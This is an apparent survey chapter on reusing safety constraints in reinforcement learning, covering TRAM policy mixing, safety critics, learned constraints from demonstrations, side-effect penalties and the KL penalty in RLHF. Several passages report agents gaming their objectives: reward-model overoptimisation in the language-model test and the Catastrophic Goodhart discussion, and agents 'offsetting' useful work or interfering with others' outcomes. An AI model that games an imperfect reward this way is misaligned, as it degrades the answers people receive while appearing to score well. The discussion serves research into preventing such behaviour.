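Chehade and colleagues argue that training with a penalty for one guessed risk may remove behaviours that would be useful under another. In their gridworld tests, the risk-aware successor features of Gimelfarb and colleagues stayed cautious even when there was no risk, because the source policies had learned caution. TRAM took the high-reward path when it was safe and changed course when a hazard appeared.

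They support the argument with a theorem that compares libraries by the lowest risk that any mixture of their policies can achieve while earning a given reward. By this standard, a risk-neutral library is at least as good as a risk-averse one if its mixtures can produce every occupancy measure that the risk-averse library's mixtures can. The proof is simple, since adding options can't make the best option worse. However, risk-neutral training doesn't guarantee that this condition holds. In the three-route example, training on expected return alone gives route B, and training with both penalties gives route C. If a new hazard appears on B, only the risk-averse library can avoid it.

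A varied library therefore requires training on varied tasks. Even then, the theorem applies to the best possible mixture, which TRAM's rule may not find.

### Hazards added after training

The first robot test used Reacher, the simulated arm from the last section. Chehade and colleagues trained four risk-neutral policies on different goals, then introduced a new goal and a barrier region. With c = 5, TRAM reduced the share of tests in which the tip of the arm entered the barrier from 85% to 26%, but the arm finished slightly further from the goal. With 100 tests, sampling error alone is about nine percentage points either way on the 26% figure.

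In Safety-Gymnasium, a robot had to reach a goal past a circular barrier of radius 0.18. Over 1,000 episodes, the share in which the robot hit the barrier fell from 50.2% to 20.9%. Risk-aware successor features improved only modestly on the method that ignored risk, because the variance of the return carries little information about where the robot goes.

The comparison also included a frozen version of SafeDSR, a method from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026). SafeDSR learns to predict reward and cost, and applies a multiplier only when choosing actions. It normally adjusts the multiplier after each episode according to the cost, but the frozen version could not. The frozen version came close to TRAM on a CVaR measure of exposure but hit the barrier more often. The main results have no error bars across training seeds, so it is unclear how much they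 depend on the particular library.

### Comparison with a retrained policy

A separate set of experiments used a different goal and a library of 39 policies. The stored risk was each source policy's probability of hitting the barrier. An occupancy measure does not determine this probability, so the bounds above do not apply.

For comparison, Chehade and colleagues trained a policy with PPO directly on the new goal and barrier for 750,000 steps, which took about 40 minutes. They used an adjustable multiplier to try to keep barrier hits to 10% of episodes. The table shows results from 300 episodes for PPO and averages over three sets of 300 for TRAM.

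| Method | Reached the goal | Hit the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained PPO | 99.7% | 24.0% |
| TRAM, c = 64,000 | 63.0% | 36.0% |
| TRAM, c = 128,000 | 36.6% | 29.0% |
| TRAM, c = 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 8.6% |

PPO missed its target by a wide margin, but it did better on both measures than TRAM at the two lower weights. TRAM was safer only at the highest weight, where it failed to reach the goal nine times in ten. A robot that never left a safe starting point would also have few hits. Chehade and colleagues conclude that neither method dominates. That is true of the whole table, but a user who needs the task done would choose PPO. There was only one PPO training run, so another might land closer to the target or further away.

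The penalty weights are so large because the source networks' action values ranged from about 100 to 100,000, while a probability is at most 1. The weight of 5 that worked in Reacher would have had almost no effect here. The average returns in these experiments were below 3, so the action values were not on the same scale as the returns, and c here does not measure the return given up per unit of risk.

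### Changing the weight and the barrier

Chehade and colleagues then tried five weights with five barrier sizes. They kept the same frozen policies and re-estimated only the stored risks. The table shows three of the sizes. Each cell gives the share of episodes that hit the barrier, then the share that reached the goal.

| c | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.18 | Radius 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 24.7%; 96.3% | 47.0%; 75.7% | 86.7%; 89.3% |
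| 64,000 | 11.7%; 78.0% | 34.0%; 61.7% | 56.3%; 64.7% |
| 128,000 | 7.3%; 59.7% | 27.0%; 33.0% | 45.0%; 43.3% |
| 256,000 | 6.7%; 35.0% | 32.7%; 27.3% | 55.3%; 39.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.0%; 22.7% | 11.7%; 12.0% | 19.0%; 8.7% |

A fixed weight does not keep risk constant. At c = 64,000, hits rise from 11.7% to 56.3% as the barrier grows, so an operator with a risk limit would have to search for a new weight each time the barrier changes.

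A higher risk weight c doesn't always reduce risk. At four of the five barrier sizes, raising c from 128,000 to 256,000 increased hits and reduced success. If TRAM found the exact optimum of J − cρ, its risk could never rise with c. Chehade and colleagues attribute the reversals to the limited number of episodes and to switching among source policies with similar risks.

The experimenters also changed the definition of risk, replacing each policy's hit probability p with −log(1 − p), which penalises high probabilities more steeply. With a barrier of radius 0.09 and c = 16,000, TRAM reached the goal in 72% of episodes and hit the barrier in 21.6%. When they instead chose a single policy for each whole episode, the closest result was 46% success with 29.3% hits, so switching policies within an episode helped.

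### The cost of re-estimating risk

TRAM does no training after the source policies are ready, but a new barrier still needs new risk estimates. Simulating one 1,000-step episode of one source policy takes about 0.94 seconds. Running 50 episodes for each of 39 policies in sequence would take about 31 minutes, and running 200 would take about two hours, compared with 40 minutes for PPO. With a separate processor for each policy, these times would fall to 47 seconds and about three minutes. Acting with 20 source policies takes only about 2.6 seconds per episode.

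Chehade and colleagues examined how many episodes an estimate needs by measuring one policy's occupancy on a grid over two of its successor features. The estimates after 50 and 200 episodes differed by 1.3% of total time. This is encouraging, but estimates for other policies may converge more slowly, and estimating rare hits takes more episodes than estimating average exposure.

If risk were measured as exposure, the operators could calculate it from stored occupancies instead of running the old policies again. They could also keep the paths of earlier episodes and count how many cross a new barrier. Either option matters more outside a simulator, where running every old policy to re-estimate its risk could mean hitting the real barrier.

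### The language-model test

The last experiment used two language models of about 7 billion parameters each, Zephyr-Qwen-2-7B and Dolphin-Qwen-2-7B, as source policies. For each token, TRAM used a reward model (a network that scores answers) to estimate the value of continuing with each language model. It then subtracted c times the KL divergence between that language model's next-token probabilities and those of a safe reference model. Unlike the fixed penalty in the robot tests, this penalty depends on the text so far, and the theory does not cover it.

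Choosing tokens without the penalty gave the highest score from the reward model, but GPT-4 rated TRAM's answers better overall in pairwise comparisons. Chehade and colleagues take this as evidence that the penalty prevents *overoptimisation*, in which a system raises its score from an imperfect reward model while its answers get worse.

The result is hard to check because the paper does not fully specify the model versions, the rule for selecting prompts, the text-generation settings or the instructions to GPT-4. The test also lacks a separate measure of harm. It supports the claim that staying near a reference can improve answers, but it does not show that a newly specified safety requirement was met.

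### Charging each action for its own risk

*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) offers an alternative to TRAM's fixed penalty for reusing old policies. It uses successor features to predict each action's future cost as well as its future reward. The score is the expected return minus λ times the expected cost from taking action a and then following policy j.

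With a weight of 15, this corrects both mistakes in the fork example. Crossing from the edge now scores 5.5 whichever policy comes next, so the robot turns back, which scores 6. With the altered policy C, heading for the zone also scores 5.5, so the robot takes route C, which scores 7.

Feng and colleagues also estimate the multiplier on the new task without training a policy on it. They run the usual Lagrangian loop, but in each round they pick the best source policy instead of improving a new one.

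With policies A and C and a limit of 0.1 on exposure, λ settles at (10 − 7)/0.3 = 10. The procedure works only if some mixture of the source policies meets the limit. It also measures the trade-off between reward and cost only within the library, so its estimate of λ may be wrong for the task as a whole. At λ = 10 the two routes tie, as often happens at the correct multiplier, so the robot might still choose A.

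In a four-room grid, Reacher and a version of Safety Gym, this method generally had fewer failures than ordinary and risk-aware successor features. Fixing λ at 0 or 1 in the grid led to more failures than estimating it. The variance-based method avoided objects that gave a positive reward with a probability of 5%, because their reward was uncertain. These agents kept learning as new tasks arrived, so the tests don't show how well frozen policies would do.

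Chehade and colleagues tested an adapted version of Feng and colleagues' one-step method in Safety-Gymnasium, and it failed at the task. Because the method was adapted, this is weak evidence against the original. However, the original requires the new cost to be a weighted sum of features that the designers chose before training, whereas TRAM can use any risk that can be estimated for each policy.

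### One policy for many limits

If the designers know what counts as harm but not how much to allow, they can give the policy the limit as an input. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) train such a policy in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They first collect data under a few limits and learn to predict reward and harm for any limit in a range. They then calculate the best action probabilities for many limits, each with its own multiplier on harm, and train one policy to reproduce them all.

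They collected data at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested 13 limits from 10 to 70. The table shows the average cost above the limit, over five seeds. One alternative adds the limit to the state in a standard Lagrangian method. The other trains a separate policy at each of the three limits with TRPO, a relative of PPO, and blends the actions of the two policies trained at the nearest limits.

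| Task | Yao and colleagues' method | Limit added to the state | Blended policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 4.50 |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 6.55 |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 47.97 |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 0.22 |

Blending failed on Drone-Run, which shows a risk of reusing separate policies. Each blended action is a weighted average of two actions, and the average of two safe actions may be unsafe for a machine with complicated dynamics. Training at six limits instead of three reduced the excess cost only to 30.20. But on Ant-Run, blending was safer than the new method and earned only about 5% less reward.

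Yao and colleagues prove that the expected violation of a limit not used in training shrinks as the number of training limits grows. The proof assumes that the training limits are evenly spaced and that each prediction separates into a part that depends on the state and action and a part that depends on the limit. The result does not extend to kinds of harm that the cost signal left out. For example, if the cost signal never penalised entering the northern half of a yard, no setting of the limit will keep a robot out of it.

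Later work extends the idea to *offline* training, which uses only recorded behaviour. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one policy that can follow several cost limits. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method, CAPS, that switches between trained policies as TRAM does. CAPS trains these policies to balance reward and cost differently, so the cost must be known before training.

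Imposing several limits at once is harder. *CORMA* (2026) tested policies on combinations of budgets that were not used in training. An earlier type of model still earned high reward but did not reliably stay within all the limits, because it remained biased towards reward. A new design with a separate component for each constraint did better. On one task, one version achieved a normalised reward of 89.7 with its worst cost at 99% of the budget, leaving almost no margin.

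A policy trained with the cost signal can plan for the risk, which TRAM's sources cannot do. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), the policy tracks how much of its cost budget remains. The method learns which actions make it possible to keep all future costs within the remaining budget, and rules out the others. At the edge of the hazard zone with no budget left, it would rule out crossing, whatever the reward. In a deterministic environment, this tracking can enforce the limit exactly.

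Some methods train an agent in advance to adapt during use. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* trains an agent that improves from its recent history without changing its parameters. The agent acts more aggressively when the user raises the safety budget and more cautiously when the user lowers it. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) lets the policy itself change on a new task but requires every policy it tries there to satisfy the constraint. Both methods need a suitable family of training tasks.

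### One policy for many levels of caution

A policy can also take the level of caution as an input. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) trains a single policy that can follow many risk measures. However, according to *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), training across many risk levels greatly increases the data and computation required.

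*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to text. During training, the model receives each prompt with a level α drawn from a chosen range. The user can then set α for each request. The model always receives the original α, so it avoids the ambiguity that Godbout and Durand found in policies that see only the current level. Changing α cannot make the model avoid a harm that the reward leaves out.

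Someone or something still has to choose the risk level. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that adjusts it during use, and reports up to seven times fewer failures than policies with a fixed CVaR level. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) describes other navigation systems that become more cautious when an obstacle is close or when the predicted bad outcomes look uncertain. It argues that these rules depend on signals chosen in advance, which may miss a danger that the robot can't fully observe. Its own method rates each action by how well it performs across a range of possible weightings of good and bad outcomes.

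## Do risk terms learned from data carry over to other tasks and policies?

With TRAM and related methods, someone has to define the harm by drawing a hazard map or writing a cost signal. Some harms are easy to recognise but hard to define in advance. An engineer can see that a robot has fallen, for example, but may not be able to list every movement that leads to a fall. Researchers have therefore tried to learn risk terms from data, either by training a model to predict failures or by inferring from people's behaviour what they avoid. Whether such a term works elsewhere depends on how specific it is to the original task, policy and environment.

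### Safety critics

A *safety critic* is a learned function that estimates the probability of a future failure after a given action in a given state. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, use one to protect a robot while it learns a new task. They need a practice environment where failures do little damage, and a signal I(s) that is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. The critic satisfies a version of the Bellman equation:

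Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there, so the prediction depends on the policy as well as on the action being evaluated. Suppose a robot steps onto a narrow bridge. Ignoring discounting, its chance of falling might be 2% if a careful policy takes over and 30% if a clumsy one does. With a threshold of 10%, the step is acceptable under the careful policy but too dangerous under the clumsy one.

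This makes the critic hard to train. It needs examples of failure, which mostly come from early policies that act almost at random. But if half of its data about the bridge comes from an early policy and half from the finished one, it predicts a 16% chance of falling and rules out a step that the finished policy could take safely. Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on episodes in which it already blocks actions whose predicted risk is above a threshold ε, so its predictions assume that later risky actions will be blocked too.

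To reuse the critic on a new task, they do the following:

1. Start from the policy learned in the practice environment.
2. At each step, draw several candidate actions from the policy and discard those with a predicted failure probability above ε.
3. Choose among the rest according to the policy's own probabilities. If none remain, take the action with the lowest predicted failure probability.
4. Update the policy on the new task's reward, with an adjustable multiplier on predicted failure, and leave the critic unchanged.

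In one simulated test, a four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, roughly a third as often as with ordinary training. The method also worked when the new task had higher foot friction. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell 1% of the time. A simulated hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice. With this method it dropped the cube less often than with any other, but it performed the task better with ordinary training. Each new task was a variant of the old one with the same kind of failure, so the tests don't show how far a critic can transfer.

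Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy tried on the new task keeps its discounted failure probability within ε. The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are correct, that the practice data covers the states and actions of the new task, and that a safe action always exists. The first assumption may not hold for a frozen critic. Suppose a new task rewards speed, and each shortcut the robot can take carries a 4% chance of falling. If the practised policy never takes shortcuts, the critic predicts a 4% chance of failure for taking one and then following that policy, which is allowed when ε is 5%. But the new policy could take ten allowed shortcuts and fall about a third of the time. TRAM's stored risks had a similar weakness, because they did not describe the combined behaviour.

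Discounting can also hide a distant failure. With γ = 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen in 30 steps has a value of only 0.04. Srinivasan and colleagues note that suitable values of ε and γ differ between tasks and environments. They tune both without using the new task, because tuning there would be unsafe.

Later work made critics more cautious. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proves a bound on the probability of failure throughout training, but some failures still occurred, mainly because the neural network's early estimates were inaccurate, which the theory does not account for. According to the paper, the method would also be expected to fail, without further assumptions, on tasks where the agent struggles even to stay stable. Yu, Liu and Turk (2020), in *Protective Policy Transfer*, train a separate policy solely to prevent events such as falls. A learned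 safety estimator determines when this policy should take over from the one doing the task. They report successful transfer to notably different environments on four simulated walking problems and a navigation problem.

### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Safety critics learn from failures, whereas *inverse constraint learning* uses only demonstrations of safe behaviour. The reasoning is that if a competent person passes up an easier way to do a task, that way probably breaks a rule.

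Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, apply this idea when the demonstrator's objective is known, such as taking the shortest path. Their method has five steps:

1. Record a safe demonstration.
2. Generate cheaper ways to do the same task that respect the vehicle's physical limits.
3. Assume that each of these breaks the unknown constraint somewhere, since the demonstrator would otherwise have preferred it.
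4. Divide the space into cells and label each one safe or unsafe, so that no demonstration enters an unsafe cell and every cheaper path enters at least one.
5. Treat a cell as certainly unsafe if no consistent labelling makes it safe.

A planner can then avoid the unsafe cells on other tasks. Chou and colleagues tested this reasoning on a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible unsafe sets. The table shows how many remain.

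| Demonstrations | Using the demonstrations alone | Using cheaper paths as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

More demonstrations could not narrow down the last three sets, because they differ in two cells and no task has a better path that passes through only one of those cells.

### Why the problem is ill-posed

Many constraints can explain the same behaviour. Knowing that a path is unsafe does not show which of its states is unsafe, unless all the others are known to be safe. Chou and colleagues use this to prove that, if a robot moves at most a distance Δx per step, only states within Δx of the edge of the unsafe region can be identified as unsafe with certainty. Even these often remain uncertain. For example, when the objective is path length, a straight demonstration has no shorter alternative, so it gives no evidence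 about the states beside it.

People also don't always choose the best path. To allow for this in a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the cost of the human's path. The assumed probability that a path was unsafe fell from 1 at 90% to 0 at 100%, so a path at 95% had a probability of 0.5. The errors were larger than in their other experiments.

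The bigger problem for reuse is excessive caution. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, point out that a constraint can fit the data by forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do. For example, a household robot that learns from a person making toast without going near the sink might learn a constraint that forbids using the sink, and then be unable to wash the dishes.

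### Learning from several tasks

Kim and colleagues address this by combining demonstrations of different tasks that share the same environment and safety constraint. A demonstration of washing dishes shows that the sink is allowed, while neither demonstration includes breaking a plate. Their method treats learning as a game:

1. Start with a candidate cost function.
2. For each task, train a policy that maximises the known task reward while obeying the candidate constraint.
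3. Choose a new cost function that assigns these policies as much cost as possible relative to the demonstrators.
4. Repeat, and keep the cost function that works best on data set aside for validation.

For a single task, they prove that one of the learned constraints produces a policy with at least the demonstrator's reward. This policy may violate the true constraint more than the demonstrator does, but the bound on the excess shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. The proof doesn't establish that the constraint will work with a new reward.

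Identifying the true cost function exactly, up to its scale, would guarantee transfer. The function has one unknown value for each pair of state and action, so Kim and colleagues require as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs, or 100 policies for 25 squares and four actions. Each policy must also reach the constraint's limit and give up some reward because of it. They consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems. In simulated control tasks, they report that learning from several tasks together revealed constraints that a single-task learner would struggle to find.

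Another proposal, by Lindner and colleagues, limits a robot to mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours. This does not require knowing the demonstrators' rewards, but Kim and colleagues object that a robot with this limit may do very badly on a new task.

### Separating the task from the constraint

The methods of Chou and Kim and their colleagues need to know the task reward. If it is unknown, the algorithm may mistake part of the task for a constraint. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, infer the two together:

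1. The designer chooses the features that the task reward may use, such as the distance to the goal.
2. The algorithm infers an overall reward that explains the demonstrations.
3. Using only the chosen features, it finds the task reward whose policy comes closest to the demonstrated behaviour.
4. It subtracts this task reward from the overall reward and treats the remainder as the constraint.

To train a policy on a new task, they scale the remainder by an adjustable multiplier and add it to the task reward. They set the limit to the highest penalty that the learned constraint gives any demonstrated step, so every demonstrated step complies.

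The main test involved a simulated tray that had to carry an object to a goal without tilting it more than 15 degrees. The method learned the constraint from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and was then tested in 6,000 environments with three types of object. It succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials, and its lead over the next-best method reached 72% with new objects. The success rates of several rival methods fell sharply with these objects.

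Jang and colleagues also tested whether their learned constraint was separate from the task reward in 100 simple reaching environments. The constraint had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while those from other methods were strongly correlated with it. This helps explain the better transfer, because a constraint that still contains the old goal can conflict with a new one. In a physical test, a robot arm learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar and then carried a T-shaped object without large tilts.

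The separation depends on the designers' choice of features. If the object's tilt were among the task features, the algorithm could count keeping it upright as part of the task. The designers would then discard the safety requirement together with the old task reward.

### Failure sets and backward reachable tubes

Even perfect demonstrations leave an ambiguity. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sets of states. The *failure set* contains states where failure has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The *backward reachable tube* contains every state from which nobody can guarantee avoiding failure, given the vehicle's dynamics and the worst possible disturbances. It includes the failure set and states such as driving fast just in front of the tree.

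They show that inverse constraint learning recovers the tube. Leaving disturbances aside, the argument is as follows:

1. A safe demonstrator never enters the tube, because failure would then be inevitable.
2. Anyone who avoids the tube also avoids the failure set, because the tube contains it.
3. The best policies for avoiding the failure set are therefore the same as the best policies for avoiding the tube, so safe demonstrations cannot distinguish between the two constraints.
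4. Now compare the demonstrator with an unconstrained learner that acts randomly enough to visit every state. If the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube, the only states that the learner visits and the demonstrator does not are those in the tube.

The last step assumes very thorough demonstrations. Combining several tasks makes the assumption more realistic, because together the demonstrators cover more of the space.

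Qadri and colleagues tested this with two versions of a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. The agile version could change its speed and turn about twice as sharply as the other. They applied Kim and colleagues' method to about 200 demonstrations of each version, with different starts and goals, and calculated the true tubes with a numerical solver. The less agile car had the larger tube, and in both cases the learned constraint resembled the tube. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier research had missed the difference between the tube and the obstacle because it often used agile systems. They attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations.

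### Two cars and a wall

Suppose two cars approach a wall at 20 metres per second. One can stop in 10 metres and the other needs 30. The failure set, hitting the wall, is the same for both. But the constraint learned from demonstrations with the first car rules out being within 10 metres of the wall at that speed, while the constraint learned from the second rules out being within 30 metres.

The 30-metre constraint will make the car that stops in 10 metres too cautious. Assuming constant braking, the constraint limits the car to about 16 metres per second at a distance of 20 metres, although the car could still stop from full speed.

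The effect of giving the 10-metre constraint to the slower-braking car depends on how the engineers use it. If they train a policy to obey the constraint throughout the journey, the car has to start braking 30 metres from the wall to avoid entering the forbidden states later, just as it would if the policy were trained on the wall itself. But if they use the constraint as an alarm that triggers braking at its boundary, the car starts braking 10 metres from the wall and hits it at about 16 metres per second.

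Qadri and colleagues analyse transfer only for policies trained to obey the constraint throughout. They conclude that a constraint learned from a very agile system causes no unnecessary caution on a less agile one, because its tube is nearly the failure set. A constraint learned from a less agile system makes a more agile one too cautious, and may leave it with no acceptable policy. These conclusions follow from comparing the tubes, and the experiments did not test transfer between the cars.

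Learning the tube is useful when the dynamics stay the same. An algorithm training the slower-braking car can reject a policy as soon as the car reaches 25 metres at full speed, before it crashes. Qadri and colleagues expect this to reduce the number of samples needed to find a safe policy. They compare the tube to a value function and the failure set to a reward function, because only the tube and the value function account for future consequences.

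The tube carries over to new policies more easily than a safety critic does. It depends on whether any policy could still avoid failure, so it doesn't change when the robot's own policy does.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems and keeping only the states that all of them forbid, to recover something closer to the failure set. For the two cars this gives the 10-metre constraint, and adding a car that stops in 1 metre would reduce it to 1 metre. They also suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on the dynamics. In earlier work, Chou and colleagues correctly recovered a feature-based rule, that the slope must stay below 0.05, from a single demonstration on hilly ground. Such a rule could apply on other hills, though a robot with better grip might not need it.

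Another approach is to leave a margin for the change in dynamics. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) bounds how much safety is lost when a policy is trained on a simplified model of a system and then used on the full system. The bound depends on how closely a low-level controller follows the policy's commands, and designers can use it to choose a stricter limit during training.

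### Relative reachability

A different approach tries to avoid listing or learning particular harms at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for changing its environment in ways that are hard to undo. A robot should walk around a vase instead of breaking it, even if its reward doesn't mention vases. It should still be able to break eggs to make an omelette, which a strict ban on irreversible changes would prevent. At each step the agent therefore receives

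task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

where d measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline, and β is the penalty weight.

To define d, they first define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x. It is the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps taken to get from x to y. With γ = 0.9, a state exactly five steps away has a reachability of 0.59, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. *Relative reachability* then averages the loss of reachability over all states:

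d = (1/number of states) × Σ max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(current; s)), summed over all states s

A simpler measure is *unreachability*, 1 − R(current; baseline), which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. Without discounting, it reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking another.

Suppose a room contains two vases, each either intact or broken, so it has four states. At first the robot can reach all four. After it breaks one vase it can reach only two, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.5. After it breaks both it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. In a room with many vases, breaking k of them gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Each broken vase adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds only about 0.001.

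### Choosing a baseline

The baseline determines which changes count against the agent. Krakovna and colleagues compare three options.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state at the beginning | The agent may prevent changes caused by others |
| Inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing since the beginning | The agent may undo its own useful work |
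| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action | A direct comparison misses delayed effects |

Penalising an agent for irreversible changes from the starting state can make it interfere with events it did not cause. In one example, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a hungry customer, who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so the agent removes the dish from the belt.

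An inaction baseline avoids this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose a vase is about to fall off a belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

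Stepwise inaction penalises each change once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. However, an agent that puts a vase on the belt does no immediate damage, and by the time the vase breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by predicting what would happen from both the current state and the baseline if the agent did nothing further. They compare the two futures at every later step, with discounting, so that delayed effects also count.

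Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations of baselines and measures with a simple learning agent in gridworlds. In one, a box blocked the way to a goal. Pushing it into a corner gave the shortest path, but the agent could never get it out. Pushing it sideways took slightly longer and kept more options open. Unreachability failed with every baseline, because both pushes were irreversible and received the same penalty. Relative reachability with the stepwise inaction baseline avoided interference, offsetting and insensitivity to the amount of damage. They call these successes a bare minimum, since there may be other bad incentives they did not consider.

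One remaining difficulty is that doing nothing can cause harm. Suppose a car is on a bend and a single step without steering would wreck it. A wrecked car can reach almost no other states, so compared with that outcome, nothing the driver does counts as a loss of reachability. Driving through a fence would then carry no penalty.

### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Turner and colleagues replace the reachability of states with the ability to pursue other goals. They argue that designers often specify the reward wrongly and have to correct it later. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

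The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest expected return that the agent could obtain under that reward after taking action a. If ∅ is the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

P(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × P(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. Dividing by the total value after doing nothing makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, provided those rewards are positive. Suppose two auxiliary goals have values of 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and 10 and 2 if it pushes a box into a corner. Then P is 4, and dividing by 16 gives 0.25. With λ = 2, the push costs 0.5 points.

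An action that raised the second value from 6 to 10 would receive the same penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that penalising changes in both directions helps avoid giving the agent an incentive to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. But this rule also penalises harmless gains, such as picking up a useful key. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer can count all changes or only losses, and can apply either rule to reachability or to attainable utility.

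In experiments, attainable utility with the stepwise baseline also avoided the three bad incentives. It can also penalise repeated damage more evenly. If each vase has its own auxiliary goal of keeping it intact, breaking the tenth vase adds as much to P as breaking the first.

That example depends on someone having thought of the vases, but the designer may not always need to know what matters. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated auxiliary rewards produced conservative and effective behaviour, although they contained no information about the correct reward. Variants of the method also compared favourably with one that preserves reachability. However, these experiments used gridworlds, where a random goal is likely to depend on something the agent can damage. In a larger environment, random goals might depend mostly on details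 that nobody cares about.

### Reusing a side-effect penalty

Both penalties are easier to reuse than a safety critic because they depend on the best policy for reaching each state or pursuing each auxiliary goal, rather than on the agent's current policy. With the stepwise baseline, the expected penalty for an action depends only on the current state and the action, so a designer can add it to the per-step reward for a different task in the same environment. In a new environment, the designer has to recalculate the reachabilities or auxiliary values.

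The penalty weight β may still need to change. Suppose a robot loses 1 point by walking around a vase, earns 50 by making an omelette, and causes a deviation of 0.5 by breaking either the vase or the eggs. With any β between 2 and 100, it walks around the vase and makes the omelette. But if it moves to a room where the detour loses 60 points, it avoids the vase only if β is above 120, and then it won't make the omelette. No β achieves both, so the designer has to specify that vases matter more than eggs.

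## What carries over between training runs of language models?

Side-effect penalties compare an agent's actions with doing nothing. The usual penalty for language models compares the trained model with an earlier version of itself, the reference model. It belongs to a late stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then trains to maximise

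average reward-model score − β × KL divergence from the reference model

where β is the penalty weight. TRAM's language-model test used the same kind of divergence, measured one token at a time.

### The KL penalty

When a language model writes a single answer to each prompt, its KL divergence from the reference is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that it writes. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1.

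Suppose a prompt has two answers, a careful one that scores 1 and a reckless one that scores 2, and the reference model writes each half the time. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the reckless answer by e (about 2.72), so the new model writes it 73% of the time. Its divergence from the reference is 0.11.

If the developers start a second run from this model and make it the new reference, with the same reward model and β, training multiplies the odds by 2.72 again and the share of reckless answers rises to 88%. A third run raises it to 95%. Together, the three runs have the same effect as a single run with β = 1/3. The model that writes the reckless answer 73% of the time has a divergence of 0.11 from the first run's reference model and zero from the second's, although its behaviour is the same. The penalty formula carries over between runs, but its value depends on each run's reference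 model.

As with any divergence penalty, the right β also depends on the scale of the reward. If a new reward model spaces its scores twice as far apart, β has to double.

### When staying close to the reference fails

Developers use the KL penalty because reward models make mistakes, and probably make fewer on answers like those the reference model writes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when this protection works. It treats the reward model's score as the answer's true value plus an error. Whether the penalty works depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

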